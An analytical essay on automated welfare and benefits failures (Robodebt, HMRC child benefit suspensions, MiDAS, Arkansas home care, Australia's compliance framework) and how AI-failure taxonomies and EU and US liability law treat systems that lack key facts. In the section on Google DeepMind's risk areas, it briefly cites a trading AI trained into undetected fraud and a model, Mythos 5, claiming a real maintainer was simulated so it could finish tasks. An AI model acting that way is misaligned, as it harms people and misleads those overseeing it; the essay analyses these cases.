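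By then the department had little excuse for not checking. Newspapers and advocates had criticised averaging since late 2016, and Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 to deal with other problems. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and that a departmental lawyer who attended sent the head of Human Services a summary. The scheme continued for two more years, stopping soon after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not show that someone had been overpaid. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had collected.

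Officials had heard since 2014 that averaging could produce wrong debts, and they acted when they could no longer defend it legally. That sequence suggests that the department's conduct did not finally change because of new information about people's earnings.

### Flights out with no recorded return

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from them between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. In 2024, HMRC began testing whether Home Office travel records could identify them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

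The Home Office looked for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Its records came mainly from passenger details that airlines collect before a journey, so they included people who booked a flight but never took it. They left out journeys by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel and across the land border with Ireland. A family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin would have a recorded departure but no recorded return.

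HMRC suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that one mother lost hers after a five-day trip to New York. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family that never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

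The table gives the results that the National Audit Office had by April 2026, with the share of investigated cases in brackets.

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by UK employment records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

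In the rollout, 14,156 claimants, or 59 per cent, either proved they were eligible or were cleared by their employment records. Other published figures are lower. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, HMRC at first said it had confirmed the eligibility of 3,673 people, while it was still working through the cases. The National Audit Office's statement *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, which leaves out everyone cleared by employment records.

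The true number could be somewhat higher or lower than 14,156. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and used a simpler employment check than in the pilot, so it may have cleared some people who had left. But its procedure was to end payments to people who did not reply, so the ineligible group may include families who were entitled to the money but missed the letter.

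### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC knew that the travel data had gaps. The Home Office had advised that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries. During the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's own payroll tax records for evidence of a current UK job before suspending anyone, which removed about one case in eight.

For the rollout, HMRC moved that check to the end of the process because experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. When it brought back a simpler version in late October, it used the records to clear 5,327 people whose payments it had already stopped. This comes close to a large-scale information test, since HMRC reversed thousands of suspensions by adding one fact about each claimant while keeping the aim of finding people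 who had left the country.

But the missing check explains less than half of the wrongful suspensions. With the check in its original place, HMRC would still have suspended the other 8,829 eligible claimants, since payroll records could not clear them. Some may have been self-employed, which payroll records don't cover. The 2024 pilot also caught eligible claimants. Of the 3,656 whose payments HMRC stopped, 1,411 (39 per cent) turned out to be eligible. HMRC treated the pilot as a success because the other 61 per cent were ineligible, a higher rate than in its other enquiries.

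So the decision to stop paying before asking for evidence was also a cause, and it depended on how much HMRC cared about wrongly stopping payments. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC accepted that some eligible people would face enquiries, but expected this to be only a "small additional administrational burden" for them. For most of them, that burden was probably a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for four more weeks while waiting for evidence would have cost about £975,000 at the 2026–27 rate for one child, or more for larger families, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved.

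HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend. That is fair as a description of the software, which only matched records, but the staff acted on the match without the one extra record that might have corrected it. Human review helps only if the reviewer has more information than the software, or the time and training to look for it.

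Reviews mostly blamed the organisation. Parliament's Treasury Committee called HMRC "cavalier". An internal audit in December 2025 found that no senior official was responsible for the project, and that junior staff had dropped the employment check at a workshop without formally assessing the risks. HMRC accepted that its oversight had been weak. The auditors also found that the rollout had, by mistake, covered five years of travel, whereas the pilot had covered only the previous 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The longer period made the matching more likely to flag a parent for a trip taken before the child was born.

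When HMRC restarted the project in March 2026, it restored the employment check, added data on ferry and rail journeys, and excluded families from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also began writing to people first and suspending payments only if they did not answer within a month. Writing first protects families whose circumstances are not recorded in any database, which the extra data can't do.

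### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years used it to accuse people of fraud without human review. When employers reported earnings for a three-month period, the program could spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt later did over fortnights. It then sent a questionnaire that asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and penalized up to four times the amount in question. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work.

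The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings made by the program alone and reversed 93 per cent of them. In roughly 31,000 cases with some staff involvement, it found an error rate of 44 per cent. The gap suggests that human review helped, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the 44 per cent error rate shows that staff involvement was a poor safeguard, as it was at HMRC.

Accurate weekly earnings data would have cleared people who had received the right amount, but not people who had been overpaid because of an innocent mistake, since the program treated silence as a sign of dishonesty. Fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire does not establish. MiDAS therefore lacked context about earnings and also had a bad rule about fraud, and either fault could lead to a false accusation.

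### Home care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Until then, nurses had used their own judgement. Under the new system they filled in a long assessment, and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Some people lost close to half their care although their health had not improved.

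A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas exposed coding errors. The software did not properly account for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people received the wrong number of hours, usually too few. These were software defects, because the nurses had recorded the conditions and the designers had intended the program to count them.

But correcting the code would not have restored everyone's hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, has described an amputee whose assessment recorded no foot problems because the foot was missing. From that answer, a program could not distinguish the amputee from someone who walks easily. Even with perfect answers, the program gave everyone in a group the same hours, whereas a nurse could have allowed for a narrow doorway or a relative who had moved away. In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because officials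 had not given the public proper notice of it, so the ruling did not settle how well the algorithm measured people's needs.

### A law that changed from "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, if someone at the last stage failed again without a reasonable excuse, the law said that the authorities *must* reduce or cancel the benefit. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that officials now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon.

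The software stayed the same and still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. Nobody considered the person's wider circumstances, and the system gave officials no opportunity to do so. By July 2024 the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. Another 45 people lost theirs later under a related provision that the employment department had not yet paused.

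Entering the afternoon appointment into the program would have changed nothing, because it had no rule for using such a fact, so the information test is negative. The program still followed its old specification exactly, but that specification no longer matched what the law required. Parliament had changed what the system was supposed to achieve, not the conditions in which it worked, so this case differs from a domain assumption that becomes false after release, such as one about a lift motor that has since worn. Even if "the law requires cancellation" were described as an assumption about the world that had become false, the repair would be the same, since the department would have to write a new rule and let officials use it.

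A misunderstanding within the department was partly to blame. Its policy team thought the lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood that their wording did not support automation. Both the department and Services Australia, the agency that made the payments, believed the amendment would only support existing practice. Services Australia had called it "critically important" to discuss the change, but seems to have accepted the department's assurance after one meeting.

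The framework had separate software problems. In 2020 the department's technical staff found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people at the penalty stage for too long. A June 2025 review by the consultancy Deloitte found the computer system so unstable that the firm could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman does not say how many of the 964 people would have kept their benefits if an official had considered their circumstances. The cancellations were unlawful even if every official would have reached the same decision, so the legal finding doesn't measure how much harm the omission caused. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million, mostly to have people make these decisions instead of the software, and partly for compensation.

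### How the evidence compares

| System | Would the missing fact have stopped the harm? | Evidence for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, actual earnings in each fortnight | Early warnings that averaged debts might be wrong; some software defects |
| UK child benefit | Often; payroll records alone cleared 5,327 people | HMRC suspended payments before asking for evidence |
| MiDAS | Partly, actual earnings in each week | A rule that treated silence as fraud |
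| Arkansas home care | Partly, if the assessment had a place for it | Coding errors for diabetes and cerebral palsy |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | No, the program had no rule for using it | A specification that no longer matched the law |

Robodebt gives the clearest positive result, but it also has the strongest evidence that officials had been warned, which makes it harder to treat missing context as a separate cause.

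### Choosing not to know

Human Services had the power to ask employers what someone had earned each fortnight, and had used it for years. It then built a program that omitted this step. On this view, officials chose to leave the earnings out, and saying "the system did not know" can make that choice sound like an accident and shifts the blame from them to a machine.

The objection is right about blame, but "ignorance" covers several situations here. An investigator can establish whether the program lacked a fact by replaying the decision, without judging anyone's conduct, because the answer depends only on what data the program had. Its designers may have made an honest mistake, as HMRC did when its search covered five years instead of one. Or they may have known that the program lacked an important fact, been able to supply it, and made it policy for the program to act without it.

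Robodebt moved the burden of proof to claimants. It asked people to explain earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. The department often wrote to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

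Failure to reply is weak evidence of a debt when letters go to the wrong address. Suppose the department writes to 1,000 people, half of whom owe money, and 60 per cent of each group don't reply because their letter went to the wrong address. Then 300 people who owe money and 300 who don't will fail to reply, so the chance that any one of them has a debt is still one half, as it was before the department wrote. A missing reply would be evidence of debt if debtors were less likely to reply than others, but the department would have to establish that before relying on it.

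The cost of checking doesn't justify recovering money without a check, even if, as a defender of the scheme could argue, no agency can investigate 866,857 cases by hand. In the invented debt program, a rightful recovery was worth +1, a wrongful one was worth −9, and each was equally likely. An agency that checks first recovers only real debts, which is worth 0.5 per case on average. Without a check, its best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. It should therefore pay up to 0.5 for a check, and leave the claimant alone if a check costs more.

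An agency might still recover money without checking if, like system A, it sincerely believed that 95 per cent of the cases were real debts. Checking first would then seem worth 0.95 minus the cost of the check, against 0.5 for recovering from everyone, so the agency would skip any check that cost more than 0.45. This would be an honest mistake about the facts, but less honest if the agency avoided learning the true rate. Human Services put Robodebt fully online without properly evaluating its pilots.

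The other possibility is that the agency cares too little about wrongful recoveries. Suppose it counts all the money it collects as a saving, so a wrongful recovery is also worth +1. Recovering from everyone is then worth 1 per case. If checking would force it to drop the false debts, its gain would fall to 0.5 per case, so it would be better off not checking, even if the check were free. An agency benefits from not knowing the truth only if it has the wrong objective and knowing would force it to stop collecting false debts. This is a possible motive, but the calculation does not show that any official at Human Services had it.

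Chosen ignorance therefore belongs under objective misspecification. The organisation put too little value on avoiding wrongful decisions, and the rule telling the program to act when a fact is missing reflects that. But the missing fact is still a cause. In Robodebt, either actual fortnightly earnings or a rule against raising debts without them would have prevented the false debts, just as either correction would have been enough for the smaller of the paired errors in the debt program. People who object to the phrase "the system did not know" are right to ask who wrote the rule, but the program still lacked the information it needed.

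The diagnosis can also change while the program stays the same. The employment department's failure to update its software in 2022 looks like an honest mistake, because each team thought the other understood the problem. In September 2023, outside lawyers warned that the cancellations might be unlawful, and by March 2024 the department had draft legal advice that made this much more certain. It did not stop the cancellations until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had chosen to continue them and had passed the risk to job seekers. HMRC, by contrast, stopped opening new cases about two weeks after the trouble became clear, though by then it was also under pressure from Parliament and the press.

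To tell an honest mistake from a choice, an investigator has to know what people were told and when. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make that easier. Agencies would have to record the basis for the assumptions behind measures like Robodebt, which would put at least some domain assumptions in writing. They would also have three months to finalise draft legal advice or document why they had not, so they could not leave unwelcome advice in draft indefinitely.

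## How published classifications and liability law treat missing knowledge

Anyone who records an automation failure in a public database, or sues over one, usually has to fit it into existing categories. Few of these are specifically for failures that happened because the system lacked a fact. Depending on the scheme, the same failure can count as poor training data, a changed environment, an impossible task or a badly designed product.

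### A right objective with imperfect beliefs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early classification of accidents, separates missing knowledge from wrong goals. It sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. In the first category, the designer writes down the wrong formal objective, so the system would do harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. In the second, the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. In the third, the objective is right and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs, but it learned from too little or bad data, or its model is too simple. For example, a robot that learned to clean offices might use methods that are dangerous in a factory.

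The condition about perfect beliefs is effectively an information test. But the causes that Amodei and colleagues list all come from training, and a well-trained robot can still lack a fact about the room it is in. They classify such a case separately, as an objective that is impractical to evaluate. Their cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that might belong to someone, and it can't keep asking people what they have lost. If it throws away somebody's phone, though, it is at least as natural to say that it lacked the information that the phone had an owner.

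The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used different categories in its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The database defines a *specification* failure as one in which the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". In a *robustness* failure, the system operated unsafely because of its environment, changes in that environment, or the inputs it received. In an *assurance* failure, people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

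The false alarm at Thule meets the first two definitions, because nobody in the Air Force intended an alarm about the moon, and the moon was part of the environment. Since designers rarely intend the accidents their systems cause, almost any accident could count as a specification failure. Robustness is nearly as broad, because a fake echo from a Soviet transmitter would also have been an input to the system. An analyst who chose that category would not have recorded whether the radar lacked a fact or an enemy had fooled it.

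### When the objective deserves the blame

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that investigators should trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some combination, rather than automatically blame the objective. To make this precise, they give each policy, or rule for acting, two scores. G_H measures the policy against the standards people have stated, and G_S measures it against the criterion the designers wrote down.

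The scores can differ without doing any harm. If G_S = a × G_H + b, with a above zero, both rank every policy in the same order. In the invented debt program, recovering the money was worth −4 and doing nothing was worth 0. Doubling both scores and adding 3 gives −5 and 3, and doing nothing still wins. The written criterion has a defect that matters only if at least one of the policies it scores highest is unacceptable:

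arg max G_S ⊄ Π_H

Here arg max G_S is the set of policies with the highest written score, Π_H is the set of acceptable policies, and ⊄ means the first set is not wholly inside the second. System B, which undervalued the harm of a wrongful recovery, has this defect because its criterion scores recovery at 0.25 and doing nothing at 0. System A does not have the defect, because its utilities, combined with the true chance of overpayment, favour doing nothing. The investigator therefore has to look elsewhere for System A's error.

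The condition can mislead when a sensor is missing. In the simplified Warsaw design, the wheel sensors gave the same reading in the air as on a flooded runway, so no rule using only those sensors was acceptable, and Π_H is empty. Every criterion then fails the test, even a perfect one. An investigator should therefore check that at least one acceptable policy was possible before concluding anything about the objective.

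Sienicki and Sienicki treat changed conditions as a separate problem. A system may still pursue the intended task when what it learned no longer applies, and its inputs can look familiar even though their relationship to the outcome has changed. The pneumonia model fits this description well, because a patient with asthma looks the same in the records whether at home or in hospital, but the risk of death is different.

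### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues argue that people who fear misspecified objectives assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, when many products don't work. They began with a public spreadsheet of more than 800 incidents and narrowed it to 283 from 2012 to 2021. They group the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures, such as overstated claims about a product.

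Missing information contributes to failures in most of these groups. Raji and colleagues call predictive policing practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist and never will. They class an Idaho program that set limits on Medicaid assistance as an implementation failure, because its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records before devising the formula. They class the use of facial recognition by Las Vegas police as an unanticipated interaction, because officers used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches in one year. The repair depends on whether nobody has the facts, the records are bad, or users supply poor inputs, but these differences are easy to miss when the cases are listed under three headings.

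One of the engineering failures that Raji and colleagues describe could be fixed without new information. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence with a wave, because it might mistake another movement for a wave. No sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy. Raji and colleagues blame the lack of a failsafe that would have kept the alarm on when the sensor was wrong.

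The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reuses this taxonomy and suggests that a task may be impossible if it needs inaccessible data, such as information that does not exist in a form computers can use or data that developers can't train on for legal or security reasons. A task that is impossible for the AI system may still be possible for the organisation using it. For example, a nurse may know something that no database contains, and the organisation can leave the decision to the nurse.

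### What annotators can tell from a news report

The AI Incident Database also has a more detailed scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Annotators label what a system was for, how it worked and which technical causes contributed to the harm. They mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable.

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed "Generalization Failure" as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents, and as a potential cause in another 24. "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture", the label that sounds most like a missing fact, was a potential cause in 20 incidents. It was not among the five most common known causes, the fifth of which had 36 incidents. This may be because annotators work mainly from news reports, and a journalist can describe a system going wrong in a new setting without knowing which facts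 its software recorded.

Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* reports on the first 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. Expert annotators were uncertain about more than half of their labels, marking 51.32 per cent as potential and 48.68 per cent as known. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident.

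Pittaras and McGregor use the example of an incident in which Facebook translated the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the Palestinian who had posted it. They give limited training data and distributional bias as the causes. Neither is a case of missing context at run time, because the translator received the whole phrase as input. The police didn't know what the post meant, which an Arabic speaker could have told them, but the GMF taxonomy covers only technical causes inside the AI system.

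Pittaras and McGregor give no figure for how often annotators agree. The near-even split measures annotators' confidence rather than their agreement, and two confident people can choose different labels. Pittaras and McGregor regard disagreement as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, and they plan to let new annotators see labels from people with other expertise. That may well improve the labels, but it would also make later agreement weaker evidence that the categories are clear. The experts who looked for the decisive step in AI agents' failures found that even complete records don't guarantee clear labels.

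A more recent count suggests that poor fit with the situation is a minor cause of failure, at least in one kind of system. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) sorts 125 failures of AI agents that relied on "skills", which are packages of guidance an agent loads for a task. Faults in how the skill carried out the task account for 86 failures (68.8 per cent), misplaced files or other outputs for 24, and mismatch with the environment for 13. In the other two, the skill should not have been applied to the task at all. But each failure gets only one label, so a skill that was both badly written and wrong for its setting is counted under only one of those problems. Poor fit could therefore have contributed to more failures than the 15 in the last two categories.

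### Whether the AI knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes four areas of risk and uses the AI's knowledge to separate two of them, misalignment and mistakes. In *misuse*, a user intends the harm. *Structural risks* arise from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, a short sequence of outputs directly causes such harm, but the AI did not know that it would. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut.

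The grid example fits context ignorance almost exactly, assuming the agent would have spared the line if it had known. Whether other cases fit depends on what "know" means, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. An AI knows a factor if it could in principle predict it, even if it couldn't put it into words. This means the factor is present in the AI or its training process, and they call it an *intrinsic reason* for the output. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the surroundings. For example, if an AI tells a normally funny joke to someone at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, it has made a mistake.

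Under this definition, some false beliefs count as misalignment. Suppose training rewards a trading system for fraud that escapes detection, and the system comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues call that misalignment because the belief comes from the system's training. Mythos 5's insistence that a real software maintainer was simulated would probably count as misalignment too, if training did favour conclusions that let the model finish its tasks. The pneumonia model is harder to classify. Bad training data count as an intrinsic reason, but the data were misleading because patients with asthma had received intensive care, which was a fact about the hospitals.

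The category of mistakes also includes more than missing facts. Shah and colleagues mention an AI that suggested adding glue to pizza to hold the cheese on because it had taken a sarcastic post seriously. A system that interpreted the same text better could have avoided that error. In another of their examples, one doctor told another something aloud and nobody typed it into the patient's record, so even a system that interpreted the record perfectly could not recover it.

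They do make the useful practical point that misalignment can be found just by examining the model's behaviour on particular inputs and the reasons for it, whereas ruling out mistakes requires looking at where and how people are using the model. They also warn that the four areas can overlap and do not cover every case, and that many real cases will be mixtures.

Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes by making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, introducing it in stages, and using "shields" that check that an action is safe before it happens. They think mistakes alone are unlikely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering and defences against attackers should catch most of them, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper.

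These measures differ in how well they handle a missing fact. A more capable grid agent might check whether any line is due for maintenance, but this helps only if a person or another system can provide the answer. A shield that compares the planned load with the line's normal limit would allow the overload unless it also had the maintenance record. Keeping the agent away from the decision works even when nobody knows which fact is missing, but it loses whatever the agent was good for.

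### Different remedies, different causes

Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that reduce them. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, likewise wanted a classification that would make it easier to choose a response. By this criterion, missing context should be a separate category if it requires a different remedy.

The criterion works in the debt example, where correcting the chance of overpayment stops system A but not system B. In real cases, one remedy often deals with several causes. When HMRC began writing to families before stopping their child benefit, it protected people whose travel records were incomplete and corrected a policy that had given too little weight to wrongful suspensions. One cause can also have several remedies. The grid operator could give the agent the maintenance schedule or require a person to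 approve heavy loads.

Remedies also change with technology. Language models can now pick out hostile posts, but that doesn't change what caused the harm on social media in 2018.

A stricter criterion avoids some of these problems. Under it, two causes are distinct if a remedy for one would leave the harm from the other in place. Suppose two power lines give identical sensor readings, but one is overdue for maintenance. The agent can't learn to tell the lines apart from more training on those readings, but it can tell them apart if it has the maintenance record. If it already has the record and ignores it, further training may help, and supplying the record again won't. So missing facts differ from poor training as well as from wrong objectives, although many classifications group missing facts with poor training.

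I think this is the most defensible version of the criterion, but it has the same weakness as the information test when the agent has no input for maintenance records. Leveson counts wrong assumptions as flawed requirements, so she could accept every result and still call the repair a better requirement.

### Defects, warnings and foreseeable harm

US product liability law has three categories that partly match the explanations for a failure, although courts have less reason to care exactly what went wrong inside a machine because they have to decide who pays. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third category, *failure to warn*, applies when the seller leaves out reasonable instructions or warnings about such a risk.

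The Knight server that missed an update looks like a manufacturing defect, because one machine in eight differed from what the firm meant to install. Most bugs are in every copy of a program, so they look more like design defects. A wrong objective is also a design problem. Missing context can be either a design problem or a failure to warn. If the maker of the password lock could cheaply have added a way to identify residents, the problem is the design. If the maker sold a care home a lock meant for offices without saying that it relies on people keeping passwords secret, the problem may be the lack of a warning.

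In a *negligence* case, a court decides whether someone failed to take reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Because the test applies to people's conduct, showing that a benefits program lacked a claimant's earnings would not excuse officials who should have foreseen the false debts.

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts doubted that software was a product, and they often regarded the harm as purely economic loss, which belongs in contract law. It is also hard to say how much testing is enough, because no amount can guarantee that a complex program has no bugs.

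Raji and colleagues reply that many AI failures are more basic than that, and that a court should have little trouble finding a system defective if it can't do its main job. They point to the "malfunction doctrine", which lets a victim use circumstantial evidence when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". The victim would not have to prove whether the objective, the code or a missing fact caused the failure. Courts have become more receptive since 2022. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

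### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

A product counts as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release, the other products it is likely to connect to, and the specific needs of its intended users. A court would therefore judge a lock made for care homes by what residents with poor memories need. If someone came to harm because of the lock, the victim would not have to prove that the maker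 was at fault, or show whether the cause was a wrong goal, a bug or a false assumption about passwords.

If a defect and the act of an attacker or other third party together cause damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount.

Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive sometimes makes this easier. A court presumes that a product is defective if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. Even so, someone injured by a program like system A or system C could win without showing whether its belief or its objective was wrong.

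The directive would not cover most of the financial harm in the trading and benefits cases. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A false debt alone would not count, but a resulting psychological illness might if the other conditions were met. Victims can still make claims under other parts of national law.

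### What science could know and what a product could sense

The directive gives manufacturers a narrow defence based on ignorance. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The word "objective" means that what the particular manufacturer knew is irrelevant. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the previous directive to include the most advanced knowledge, provided that it was accessible.

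What the product could sense is a separate matter. The table applies the distinction to three earlier cases, which the directive does not cover, and to an invented one. In the invented case, a patient's new medicine makes an insulin pump's sensor give false readings, and no existing test could have revealed this effect.

| Missing fact | Could the system use it? | Could anyone have discovered the problem? |
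|---|---|---|
| The moon was causing the echoes at Thule | No | Yes, engineers had detected radar echoes from the moon in 1946 |
| The wheels were sliding, in the simplified Warsaw design | No | Yes, by testing wheels on a wet runway |
| Intensive care had kept patients with asthma alive | No | Yes, doctors knew how hospitals treated them |
| The medicine was distorting the pump's readings | No | No |

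The defence could succeed only for the pump. Run-time ignorance is the same in all four cases and makes no difference. Design-time ignorance helps the maker only when nobody could have known better. This allocates losses sensibly, because a maker who could escape liability by leaving out a sensor would have a reason to leave it out.

A maker's responsibility for software can continue after the sale. Normally a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, that is still within the maker's control. If researchers later discovered the medicine's effect and the maker could still update the pump, the maker would risk liability by doing nothing. A maker can therefore be liable for a domain assumption that becomes false after release, even if it was reasonable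 when the designers made it.

Countries can exclude or limit the state-of-knowledge defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, so a Finnish patient could claim for the pump's error even though nobody could have predicted it. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

Not every country will have its law ready in time. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026, while twelve others had drafts and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in late November, and that Bulgaria's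 would apply retroactively if parliament adopted it after the deadline.

The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in early 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).
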